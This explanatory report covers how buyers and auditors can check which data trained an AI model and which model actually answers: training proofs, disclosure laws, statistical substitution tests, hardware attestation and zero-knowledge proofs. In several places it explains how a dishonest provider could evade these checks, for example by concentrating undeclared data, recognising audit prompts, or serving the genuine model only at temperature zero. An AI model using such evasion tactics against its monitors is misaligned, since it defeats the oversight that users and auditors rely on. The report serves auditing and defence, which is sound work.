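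Such openness is rare. In May 2026, Schlag (2026), one of the leaders of Apertus, compared Apertus with the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and GPT families. All but GPT had published weights, and none had made its training data available. Schlag has an interest in the comparison, and it leaves out OLMo. But outside graders have judged the big providers' data disclosures similarly.

Full openness is also hard to maintain. Apertus 1.5, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, came out in July 2026. In its summary that month, the institute listed the new version's text-preparation pipelines as "soon to come". It had also reused the January 2025 opt-out list, although the data ran to April 2026. That list alone would miss sites whose owners opted out after January 2025.

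### Proving what a model learned from

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset alone. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights.

The most direct method is to repeat the training and compare the results, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that this takes as much computing as the original run, and that providers are unlikely to hand over the data and weights. The original run for the larger Apertus model used up to 4,096 chips.

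Choi and colleagues instead looked for traces that training data leaves in the model. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just been trained on, so a verifier with saved checkpoints can test whether this improvement appears at the right time for each declared batch. The trainer also commits in advance to the random seed that sets the order of the data. The method takes little compute, but it has trouble detecting undeclared data if the trainer also uses all the declared data, because the declared data still leaves the expected traces. An auditor checking a claim such as "no resident's conversation went in" needs to rule out such additions.

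Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a model was trained on particular data without revealing the data, but they are slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a scheme that takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights. Training involves many thousands of updates, and commercial models can be thousands of times larger.

Liu and Sharma's method is the most practical so far. At every update, the trainer's software records short fingerprints of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data. It then replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. The fingerprint comes from multiplying the weights by a fixed set of numbers, which is fast enough to do at every step. A cheat would have to alter a great many weights to keep the fingerprint unchanged, which makes the replay more likely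 to expose the change. On a model with 2 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory. In tests, it caught undeclared additions, omissions and substitutions of data almost every time at the amounts that matter for poisoning.

Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly through the run. A random check of 1% of updates will miss every false one less than 1% of the time if there are 500, but about 90% of the time if there are only ten. A cheat therefore has reason to pack the extra data into a few updates. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning takes more documents when they are packed densely into each batch, which makes this tactic harder but doesn't rule it out. A trainer can also check more updates, but this costs more.

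The method's fast version also relies on disguised software running on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify this software. They tested no model with more than 2 billion weights, while the larger Apertus model has 70 billion. Today the method is more realistic for a small tuning run like the benefits company's than for training a leading commercial model.

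### What disclosure laws ask for

The European Union and California both require developers to publish information about training data. The EU's AI Act has required a public summary since 2 August 2025, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Enforcement began a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before the duty applied. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a high-level summary on the developer's website.

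| Question | EU template | California's AB 2013 | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data? | Names of large public datasets, and a general description of others | Sources or owners of the datasets | The exact version and hash of each file |
| How much? | A broad band, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Number of data points, which may be a general range | Counts before and after each filter |
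| With what permission? | Whether the provider bought licences, and how it respected opt-outs | Whether data was copyrighted, bought or licensed, or contained personal information | The licences and opt-out records themselves |
| What changed? | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Each program's version and settings, with input and output hashes |
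| Is it this model's data? | The provider's statement | The developer's statement | A signed manifest with independent records, or a proof of training |

Neither law requires the evidence in the last column, partly by design. Blankvoort and colleagues quote the AI Act's explanation that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. The summary is meant to help people such as authors enforce their rights, while protecting trade secrets.

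Many summaries fall short even of that more modest standard. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that grew out of their work, has since found 80, but could not find the required summaries for another 46 models. Of the 64 summaries it has graded, those from small and open developers generally did best. Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. If a model is closed, though, outsiders cannot check what its summary discloses, whatever grade it receives.

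A provider could instead give an auditor confidential access to the manifests, the logs and enough of the data to test them. The city's contract with the benefits company can require this access and give the city the right to have its own cloud host record which files each tuning run opens.

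## How to test from outside which model is answering

The benefits company claims that version 3.2 wrote every answer residents received in March. Good training records do not prove this, because the company could have answered some residents with another model. The city's auditor sees only the text of the answers, but that text is useful evidence because two models rarely assign the same probabilities to words.

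### Why the wrong model might answer

Many customers reach models through resellers, which pass each request on to a model and return its reply. The simplest reason for a reseller to substitute a different model is money. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A reseller that bills for Opus but answers with Sonnet halves its output costs. It can also use Sonnet for only a tenth of requests, which saves less but is much harder to notice.

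A provider may instead serve the right model in compressed form. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits cuts the memory they need by about three quarters, usually with some loss of quality. Some providers advertise this. It misleads buyers only when the provider sells the compressed version as the original.

An honest provider can also degrade a model's responses by mistake. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A separate bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic's tests did not detect the drop in quality,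 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Tests of Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download, show how much the serving software matters. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the developer, Moonshot AI, sent 4,000 requests to each company selling access to K2. It then measured how closely each service matched its own official service in deciding when to use a tool. In November 2025, the official service scored only 84% on average when compared with itself, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80%. Most vendors of the September version of K2 passed, but Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. Several vendors that passed produced tool requests in a valid format only about 72% of the time, compared with 100% for the official service.

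A low score doesn't prove that a vendor swapped the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer reports running the published K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The weights were correct throughout, but the model made only 218 successful tool requests, against 1,286 on the official service, mainly because vLLM left out a marker telling the model that its turn to reply had begun. Repairs to the prompt formatting raised the number to 1,007.

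In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot later reported widespread gaps between its official service and those of other vendors. Its newer test suite has six parts and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. The suite can show a buyer that a service works badly, but checking whether another model is answering requires a different kind of test.

### Why identical requests get different answers

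Services normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same request. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Because of this randomness, a tester cannot identify the model just by sending the same request to the service and to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but rounding can still change the answer. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

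A verifier therefore needs a statistical test, and two numbers describe how good it is. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test flags an honest service, and the power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one. Neither means much alone, since a test that never flags a service has no false alarms and no power. Power also depends on the substitute model, the share of requests it answers and the number of test requests, so a report of a test's power should state all three.

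### Two earlier tests

Model equality testing needs only text answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how much the two sets of answers differ, character by character or token by token, and flags the service if the difference is larger than normal for two sets from the same model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor collects one answer to each prompt from the service and many, typically 100, from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall, then ranks the service's answer among the others. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the models probably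 differ. The test works with ordinary prompts, which makes it harder for a cheating provider to recognise an audit and switch to the real model.

Zhu and colleagues found their test more powerful than model equality testing, but they kept the temperature and similar settings the same on both sides of the comparison. Real providers choose their own settings and seldom document them. Some add standing instructions or penalise repetition. These choices all change the text, so a test tuned to one set-up may wrongly flag honest providers who use another. If the verifier loosens the test until all honest providers pass, the test may no longer detect any dishonest ones.

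Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *API-TAIL*. They adapted both tests to tolerate a range of honest settings and sent 200 requests to services that answered 10% of them with a substitute model. In the main comparisons, both tests had a power of zero.

### API-TAIL, step by step

API-TAIL, published in October 2026, tests whether a service sometimes substitutes another model for the one it claims to use. Occasional substitution makes a few answers very odd, whereas an honest but unusual setting makes all of them a little odd. The method removes the shift that all the answers share and counts the odd ones that remain. The verifier needs the claimed model's weights and one answer to each of about 200 prompts.

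**Score the surprise.** The verifier feeds each answer through her own copy of the model, which gives the probability of every token at every position. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high. From each token's surprise *s* she subtracts the average surprise *H* that the model itself would produce at that position. She adds up the differences and divides by the standard deviation expected for the whole answer:

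z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise at each position. Suppose an answer has 20 positions, and at each one the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. The model would choose the less likely word about twice. An answer with the less likely word at five positions would score z = 2.2, and one with it at seven would score 3.7.

If an honest provider runs the model at a higher temperature than the verifier assumed, all its answers will look too surprising. The verifier therefore recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to nearly zero. A substitute's answers also shift this temperature slightly; in one test, 10% substitution moved it from about 0.50 to 0.57. Without this step, the method's power fell to zero in three of the four main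 tests.

**Count the odd answers.** The verifier counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set the threshold, the tester runs her own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, with different temperatures, penalties, standing instructions and levels of compression. For each set-up, she simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the number of odd answers that only 5% of them exceed. She uses the largest of these numbers as the threshold. In the four main tests, it was between 5 and 8 odd answers out of 200.

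### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that appeared honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Gemma-4-31B-it. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the services obeyed the temperature setting. For each model, they tested replies of up to 30 tokens and replies of up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. To measure how often the method detects substitution, they mixed real answers from a substitute model into answers from the claimed model. The main substitutes were closely related models, namely the previous release of Qwen and a Gemma model that uses only part of its network for each token.

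| Test | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short replies | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, long replies | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, short replies | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Gemma, long replies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |

The power figures apply when the main substitute answers 10% of requests. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees, and scoring the answers took two to eight minutes on one chip.

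Unrelated models were easier to catch. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 10% of requests, the audit flagged it nearly every time, and at 5% the test's power was still between 0.56 and 0.96. On long replies, the audit almost never detected the previous Qwen release when it came from its developer's own platform. The test's power was 0.00 at 10% substitution, with either 200 or 400 requests, and 0.07 at 25% substitution. When the same release came from a different provider, the audit caught it 69% of the time. A buyer therefore can't infer the test's power from the substitute's name alone.

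The false-alarm rates hold only for services whose settings resemble those the verifier allowed for. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the allowed settings, the audit of short Qwen replies flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. Even with the full list of settings, 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones flagged a provider that openly adds its own standing instructions. A flag shows that the text doesn't fit the claimed model under the allowed settings, and there may be an innocent explanation.

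The method is also poorly suited to detecting compression, because the legitimate set-ups include compressed versions. Services running 4-bit weights almost always passed the test when replies were short.

### Repeating the audit

An audit with a power of 0.33 misses the substitution about two times in three. If the auditor runs five independent audits and flags the company when any of them raises an alarm, she has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.67⁵) of catching it.

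But false alarms accumulate too. At a rate of 3.5% per audit, the chance of at least one false alarm in five audits is 1 − 0.965⁵, or about 16%. If the verifier requires at least two alarms out of five, the false-alarm rate drops to about 1%, but the power drops to 53%. A single audit of 400 requests has a power of 62% with less than half as many requests, because it pools the evidence and uses a threshold calculated for that sample size. These calculations also assume that the audits are independent. If an honest provider has an unusual setting that the verifier did not allow for, every audit may flag it, and repeating the audit will make a wrong verdict look more certain.

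How far a flag can be trusted also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 providers substitute a model at the rate in the short Qwen test, and the other 950 are honest. One audit of each provider would flag about 17 of the cheats. If all the honest providers had a 3.5% false-alarm rate, about 33 of them would also be flagged, so two thirds of the flags would be wrong. A single flag is a good reason to ask the provider about its settings and run a larger test, but not to cancel a contract.

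A test of 200 answers cannot detect very rare substitution. At 0.8%, the initial rate of Anthropic's routing error, only one or two of those answers would come from the wrong set-up, well below any of the thresholds.

### Sharing the random seed

Testing which model is answering is hard largely because the verifier doesn't know which random choices the provider made. Token-DiFR, the main method from Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of this uncertainty by having both use the same seed, the starting value from which a computer generates "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so if the provider and the verifier also use the same weights and sampling code, they should choose almost exactly the same tokens.

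In a common way of sampling, the model first gives each possible token a score, called a logit. The software then adds random noise multiplied by the temperature and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier recalculates these totals from her own copy of the model and the shared seed. For each token she computes a margin:

margin = (logit + T × noise) of the verifier's token − (logit + T × noise) of the provider's token

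Suppose the answer so far is "You", the temperature T is 1, and there are only three possible next tokens.

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Margin if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| "may" | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| "must" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The verifier's software picks "may". If the provider also returned "may", the margin is zero. Rounding can change the choice when two totals are nearly tied, but the margin is then tiny, so a margin of 1.7 is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps very large margins to limit the effect of any single token, averages the margins over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from machines that correctly run the claimed model.

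Karvonen and colleagues report that, in most of their set-ups, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's. The rate fell to 95% for one model when the provider and verifier ran different serving software. Models compressed to 4 bits still matched on 92% or 93% of tokens, so the match rate distinguishes them from models run by honest providers less clearly than the size of the margins does. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was close to zero for honest providers and 0.04 after 4-bit compression.

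For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.9993. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the compressed model scores higher than one from the unmodified model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A stricter version of the measure, which covers only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's short-term working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

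The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A provider can adjust a compressed model's temperature until its text has the same average surprise as the original's. In the experiments, this adjustment defeated a test based only on average surprise, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

A verifier who doesn't have the provider's seed can test at temperature zero, where the software adds no random noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens for each. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the real model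 only at temperature zero.

### What each test needs

| Method | What the verifier needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy | Little power once it allows for varied honest settings |
| Rank-based uniformity | The weights, and about 100 local answers per prompt | The same |
| API-TAIL | The weights, a machine to run them, and a list of legitimate settings | Can miss close relatives and compression |
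| Token-DiFR | The weights, the seed, the sampling code, and a reference machine | Needs the provider's cooperation, except at temperature zero |
| Reseller fingerprinting | Access to a trusted official service | Cannot check the official service itself |

The reference machine need not match the provider's exactly, but a close match helps. Using Token-DiFR's standard score, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when they allowed for several types of chip. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needs no seed, but the provider must change its software to send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with its answers.

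Closed models are harder for outsiders to check because API-TAIL and both DiFR methods require the weights. Outsiders can usually, at best, compare a reseller with the developer's official service. Miao and colleagues do this with five simple prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in what they pick when asked to choose at random, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The auditor first collects 5,000 answers from the official service, which cost at most $0.96 for the four models they priced. Each later audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For those four models, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller used one model for every request, whether the advertised model or a substitute.

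This test also gave frequent false alarms for some models after harmless changes, such as adding a neutral instruction or slightly changing the temperature. A reseller could evade it by learning to recognise the five prompts and sending only those to the real model.

This comparison also can't show which model the official service is running. If the developer replaces the model, the reference changes with it. An old fingerprint might reveal a change, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the cause was a new model, a new instruction or a bug. To find out, she would need confidential access to the weights, or hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof from the developer.

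Unlike most customers, the city can write these needs into its contract. It can require the company to deposit a copy of version 3.2 with the city's cloud host and to record the seed for every answer. The city's gateway already stores the answers, so the auditor can replay a random sample of March's real traffic instead of sending test prompts that the company might recognise. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so checking 500,000 tokens would cost very little. But the company may have no weights to deposit if it tuned a closed model through another developer's service.

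Even this check can't establish that version 3.2 wrote *every* answer. Token-DiFR is most reliable on batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, while a typical benefits answer might have 200. A sample that passes makes widespread substitution unlikely, but it can't show which model wrote a particular resident's answer.

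## How secure hardware and cryptography can prove a computation

Statistical tests can't show which model wrote a particular answer, but two other methods attach evidence to each answer. In one, the server's processor signs a statement of what it is running. In the other, the provider supplies a mathematical proof that the answer came from particular weights. Neither method requires the provider to reveal the weights.

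### Measurement, attestation and the client's check

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor with its own encrypted memory. The machine's owner can switch it off but is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside.

When a TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of the firmware and software it is about to run. The chip then signs the measurements with a secret key that never leaves it, producing an attestation. The attestation can also include other data, such as the hash of a model's weights or an encryption key that the TEE has just generated.

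Suppose the city's gateway is about to send a resident's question to the benefits assistant. It sends the server a random number, and the server returns an attestation containing that number, so the company can't reuse an old attestation. The gateway checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If the approved program's measurement begins 7d2a and the one in the attestation begins 91f0, the gateway doesn't send the question. If the measurements match, it encrypts the question with the key from the attestation, and only that TEE can decrypt it.

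This check identifies the model only if the attestation covers the weights as well as the software. Proving that version 3.2 wrote every answer in March also requires the TEE to sign the hash of each answer together with the hash of the weights. Without that signature, an auditor in April can't link a stored answer to the machine that produced it.

Outsiders also need to check the list of approved measurements. They need the programs themselves, because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does, and they need to know that everyone has the same list.

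### Private Cloud Compute

Apple addresses this problem with a public log. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) service handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and is designed to keep them private even from Apple's own staff. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), which introduced the design, Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in the log, which it can add to but can't alter undetected. Before sending a request, the user's device gets a list of available servers and checks their certificates and attestations. It encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

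To run a version that copied people's requests, Apple would have to put it in the log, where researchers could find it, because devices would otherwise send it nothing. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if an update comes out. The log makes a bad release discoverable but does not always prevent its use, because a device may use a release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it.

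Apple also left out the remote login that engineers normally use to repair servers, because anyone with that access could read users' data. Requests carry no name or account, and they travel through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. An attacker who breaks into one server therefore can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. The new version uses NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud*. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* described the launch as a preview, with all the protections to be phased in over the summer. Google is also previewing a similar kind of machine for other customers,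 and InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert will check attestations independently of Google.

Small companies can also offer this. The journal app solstone sends work that is too heavy for a user's computer to a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud, as jer and extro explain in *confidential processing* (2026). The app first checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, from the virtual security module that records what the machine booted, and from the NVIDIA GPU. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The values it accepts are part of its open-source code, so the company can't change them without issuing a new release that anyone can read. For a service with few users, this is simpler than running a public log.

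### What the client still has to trust

A valid signature shows that someone used a certain key. The client trusts the chip maker's assurance that the key exists only inside a genuine chip. A maker that kept copies of its keys, or certified a fake chip, could produce attestations that pass every check. The client also relies on the maker to design the chip's isolation well and to disclose when that isolation fails. Physical attacks on servers have undermined the attestations of some chips. Clients can reduce the risk by refusing chips with outdated firmware, as solstone's app does, but this helps only with flaws that an update can fix.

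In the original PCC, Apple designs the chip, writes the software, keeps the log and runs the servers. It tries to compensate by having a third-party observer monitor how its teams check each server before use, and by commissioning an independent auditor's report on its controls over that process. The version on Google's cloud divides the hardware among several makers, which gives each one less control, although a serious flaw in one maker's part alone may still expose users' data.

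A TEE will also correctly attest to a program that has a bug, so the protection depends on someone competent reading the published software and someone examining the log.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, including attestation. Some commercial technology existed for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Two governments that want to check each other's AI systems might face such an opponent, but a city buying a benefits assistant doesn't.

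### Running a safety test inside the hardware

When an auditor wants to test a closed model, the provider won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the test questions because the provider could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) has both parties send these to a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead of to each other.

The TEE starts from a published program and generates a fresh encryption key, which it includes in its attestation. The provider and the auditor each check the attestation, then encrypt the model and the test, respectively, for the TEE. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall score, along with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. That attestation goes into a public log.

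Later, a user can send questions to another TEE that is supposed to run the tested model. This TEE compares the hash of its model with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the score. The user can then tell that the answers come from the model the auditor tested, without the weights being shown to the auditor or the test to the provider.

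Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The protected part of Amazon's machines had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers had to compress the model by rounding its weights to 4 bits. They compared the prototype with the same compressed model on ordinary processor cores and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

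| | In the TEE | Same number of ordinary cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU, mostly because the TEE had no GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary cores with the GPU. On the same number of cores, isolation slowed the model by only about 10%, but the price doubled because a TEE with four cores needs a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary one. PCC already uses such GPUs on Google's cloud.

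A test is affordable even at the prototype's prices because it happens only once. Generating 1,000 benefits answers of 200 tokens each would cost less than $12. It would take about 30 hours, compared with less than 20 minutes on a GPU.

The test scores are a more serious concern. The compressed model did more than seven percentage points worse on general knowledge, partly because of the compression and partly because it had less room for its input. A TEE can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this doesn't show that it scores as well as the original. The city should require the company to serve exactly the version the auditor tested.

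The prototype also concentrates trust in Amazon, which makes the secure hardware and owns the data centre. The parties could repeat the test on chips from several makers, and anyone could then choose which attestation to believe. But each additional chip gets a copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one chip could leak both.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A verifier who checks a zero-knowledge proof does not have to trust the chip maker. The provider first commits to the model, usually by building a hash tree over the weights and publishing its root, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each question, the provider runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on that question. The verifier then runs a short program that checks the proof against the root and accepts or rejects it.

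The check can be much shorter than the original calculation because two different polynomials agree at very few points. For example, 2x + 3 and 3x + 1 are equal only when x is 2. Suppose a provider claims that a calculation gives the first when it gives the second. A verifier who tests one value of x, picked at random from 1,000, will catch the false claim 99.9% of the time. Proof systems turn the steps of a model's calculation into claims of this kind and pick from more than 10⁷⁰ values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. The provider has to commit to its claim before it learns which value the verifier will test. It also masks the numbers it reveals with random ones to keep the weights secret.

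Producing the proof is slow because the provider has to do a lot of cryptographic work for every elementary step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. It reports that zkLLM, a system for language models, takes around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights. Even if one such proof covered a whole benefits answer, proving 1,000 answers a day would require more than ten machines running around the clock.

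### Proving one layer at a time

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses this structure to split one large proof into many small ones.

For each layer, the provider proves that the committed weights turn that layer's input into its output. It also publishes a fingerprint of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that the fingerprint of each layer's output matches that of the next layer's input, through to the final answer. If the provider uses weights that need less compute in layer 7, it can't produce a valid proof for that layer. If it feeds layer 8 numbers from another model, the fingerprints don't match.

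Splitting the work lets several machines prove different layers at once, and no machine has to hold the whole calculation in memory. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes.

Proofs still take a long time to produce. On one ordinary processor, Wang needed 94 seconds to prove a single layer of a small model that represents each token with 128 numbers. With 256 numbers per token, the proof of a full layer ran out of memory. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, uses 768. Wang projects that proving one run of it would take about 14 minutes on a GPU, or two minutes on 12 GPUs, but has not measured this. Today's commercial models are far larger than GPT-2, so Wang recommends the method for medical or legal decisions that can wait, and for checking a sample of answers afterwards.

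A verifier can save time by checking only the layers where errors would matter most. But the provider must not know which layers she will check, and she loses the near-certainty that a full proof gives.

The proof covers a slightly altered version of the model's calculation. Proof systems handle addition and multiplication well, but some of a model's functions, such as exponentials, have no simple equivalent in those operations. Wang replaces these functions with tables of 65,536 precomputed values. This changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.0001, too little for users to notice.

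Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights from the verifier, but they don't hide the question from the provider, which has to read it to answer. A TEE can protect both the weights and the question, which is a considerable advantage for a service that handles residents' benefit claims.

### A faster proof with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few steps of the calculation. A model consists of many small units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The server records every neuron's output in a hash tree and publishes the root along with its answer, so it can't change the record afterwards.

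The verifier picks one of the final neurons at random and asks the server for its value and inputs. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the committed weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the function leaves positive numbers unchanged. The neuron's value should be 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the server recorded 0.9, the verifier rejects the answer. If the server recorded 0.4, the verifier picks one of the inputs at random, checks the neuron that produced it, and repeats this until it reaches the original question.

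She follows a path because checking isolated neurons doesn't work well. In the experiments, two models usually differed only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would often pass. The path also has to end at the real question, which the server can't alter.

This protocol gives up a good deal for speed. It reveals some of the model's internal values, so it isn't zero-knowledge. Its main guarantee applies only if the server substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently, and a lightly compressed copy may not differ enough. The guarantee also rests partly on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. In those tests, the method always told very different models apart, and several natural ways of forging the record failed, but a cleverer forgery may exist.

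The speed makes random audits practical. Suppose the company used a very different model for 10% of its answers. If the auditor picked 50 answers at random to check after the company had committed to all of them, she would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one that came from the other model. A contract with a penalty larger than the savings from cheating would then deter most companies.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two competing servers. If the servers' answers differ, a referee narrows the disagreement to a single step and recalculates only that step. The number of rounds this takes grows very slowly with the size of the model, but the buyer has to pay for both servers, and the method works only if at least one of them is honest.

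### Which weights did the provider commit to?

A valid proof shows that an answer was computed with the committed weights. It doesn't show that the model is any good, so bad advice on disability benefits can come with a valid proof. It also doesn't show that the weights are the ones the provider advertised. If the benefits company commits to the weights of version 3.1 and labels them 3.2, every proof will pass. An attestation that contains the wrong model's hash will pass too.

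In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that relies on a trusted registrar to record each model before anyone uses it. They state that the protocol guarantees neither correct registration nor the quality of the model. It also takes some numbers in the calculation as given, so they don't regard their experiments as verifying a language model from start to finish.

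The city can close the first gap fairly easily if its auditor gets confidential access to version 3.2 once, to compute the hash of the weights, match it to the signed training manifest and run her tests. From then on, she can compare that hash with the one in every attestation or proof. If the company built its assistant on another developer's closed model, that developer has to allow the inspection and run the secure hardware. Behavioural tests have to address the second gap, which is whether the model is any good.

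### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Attestations and logs depend on digital signatures, and some of the mathematics behind widely used cryptography has come into doubt. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

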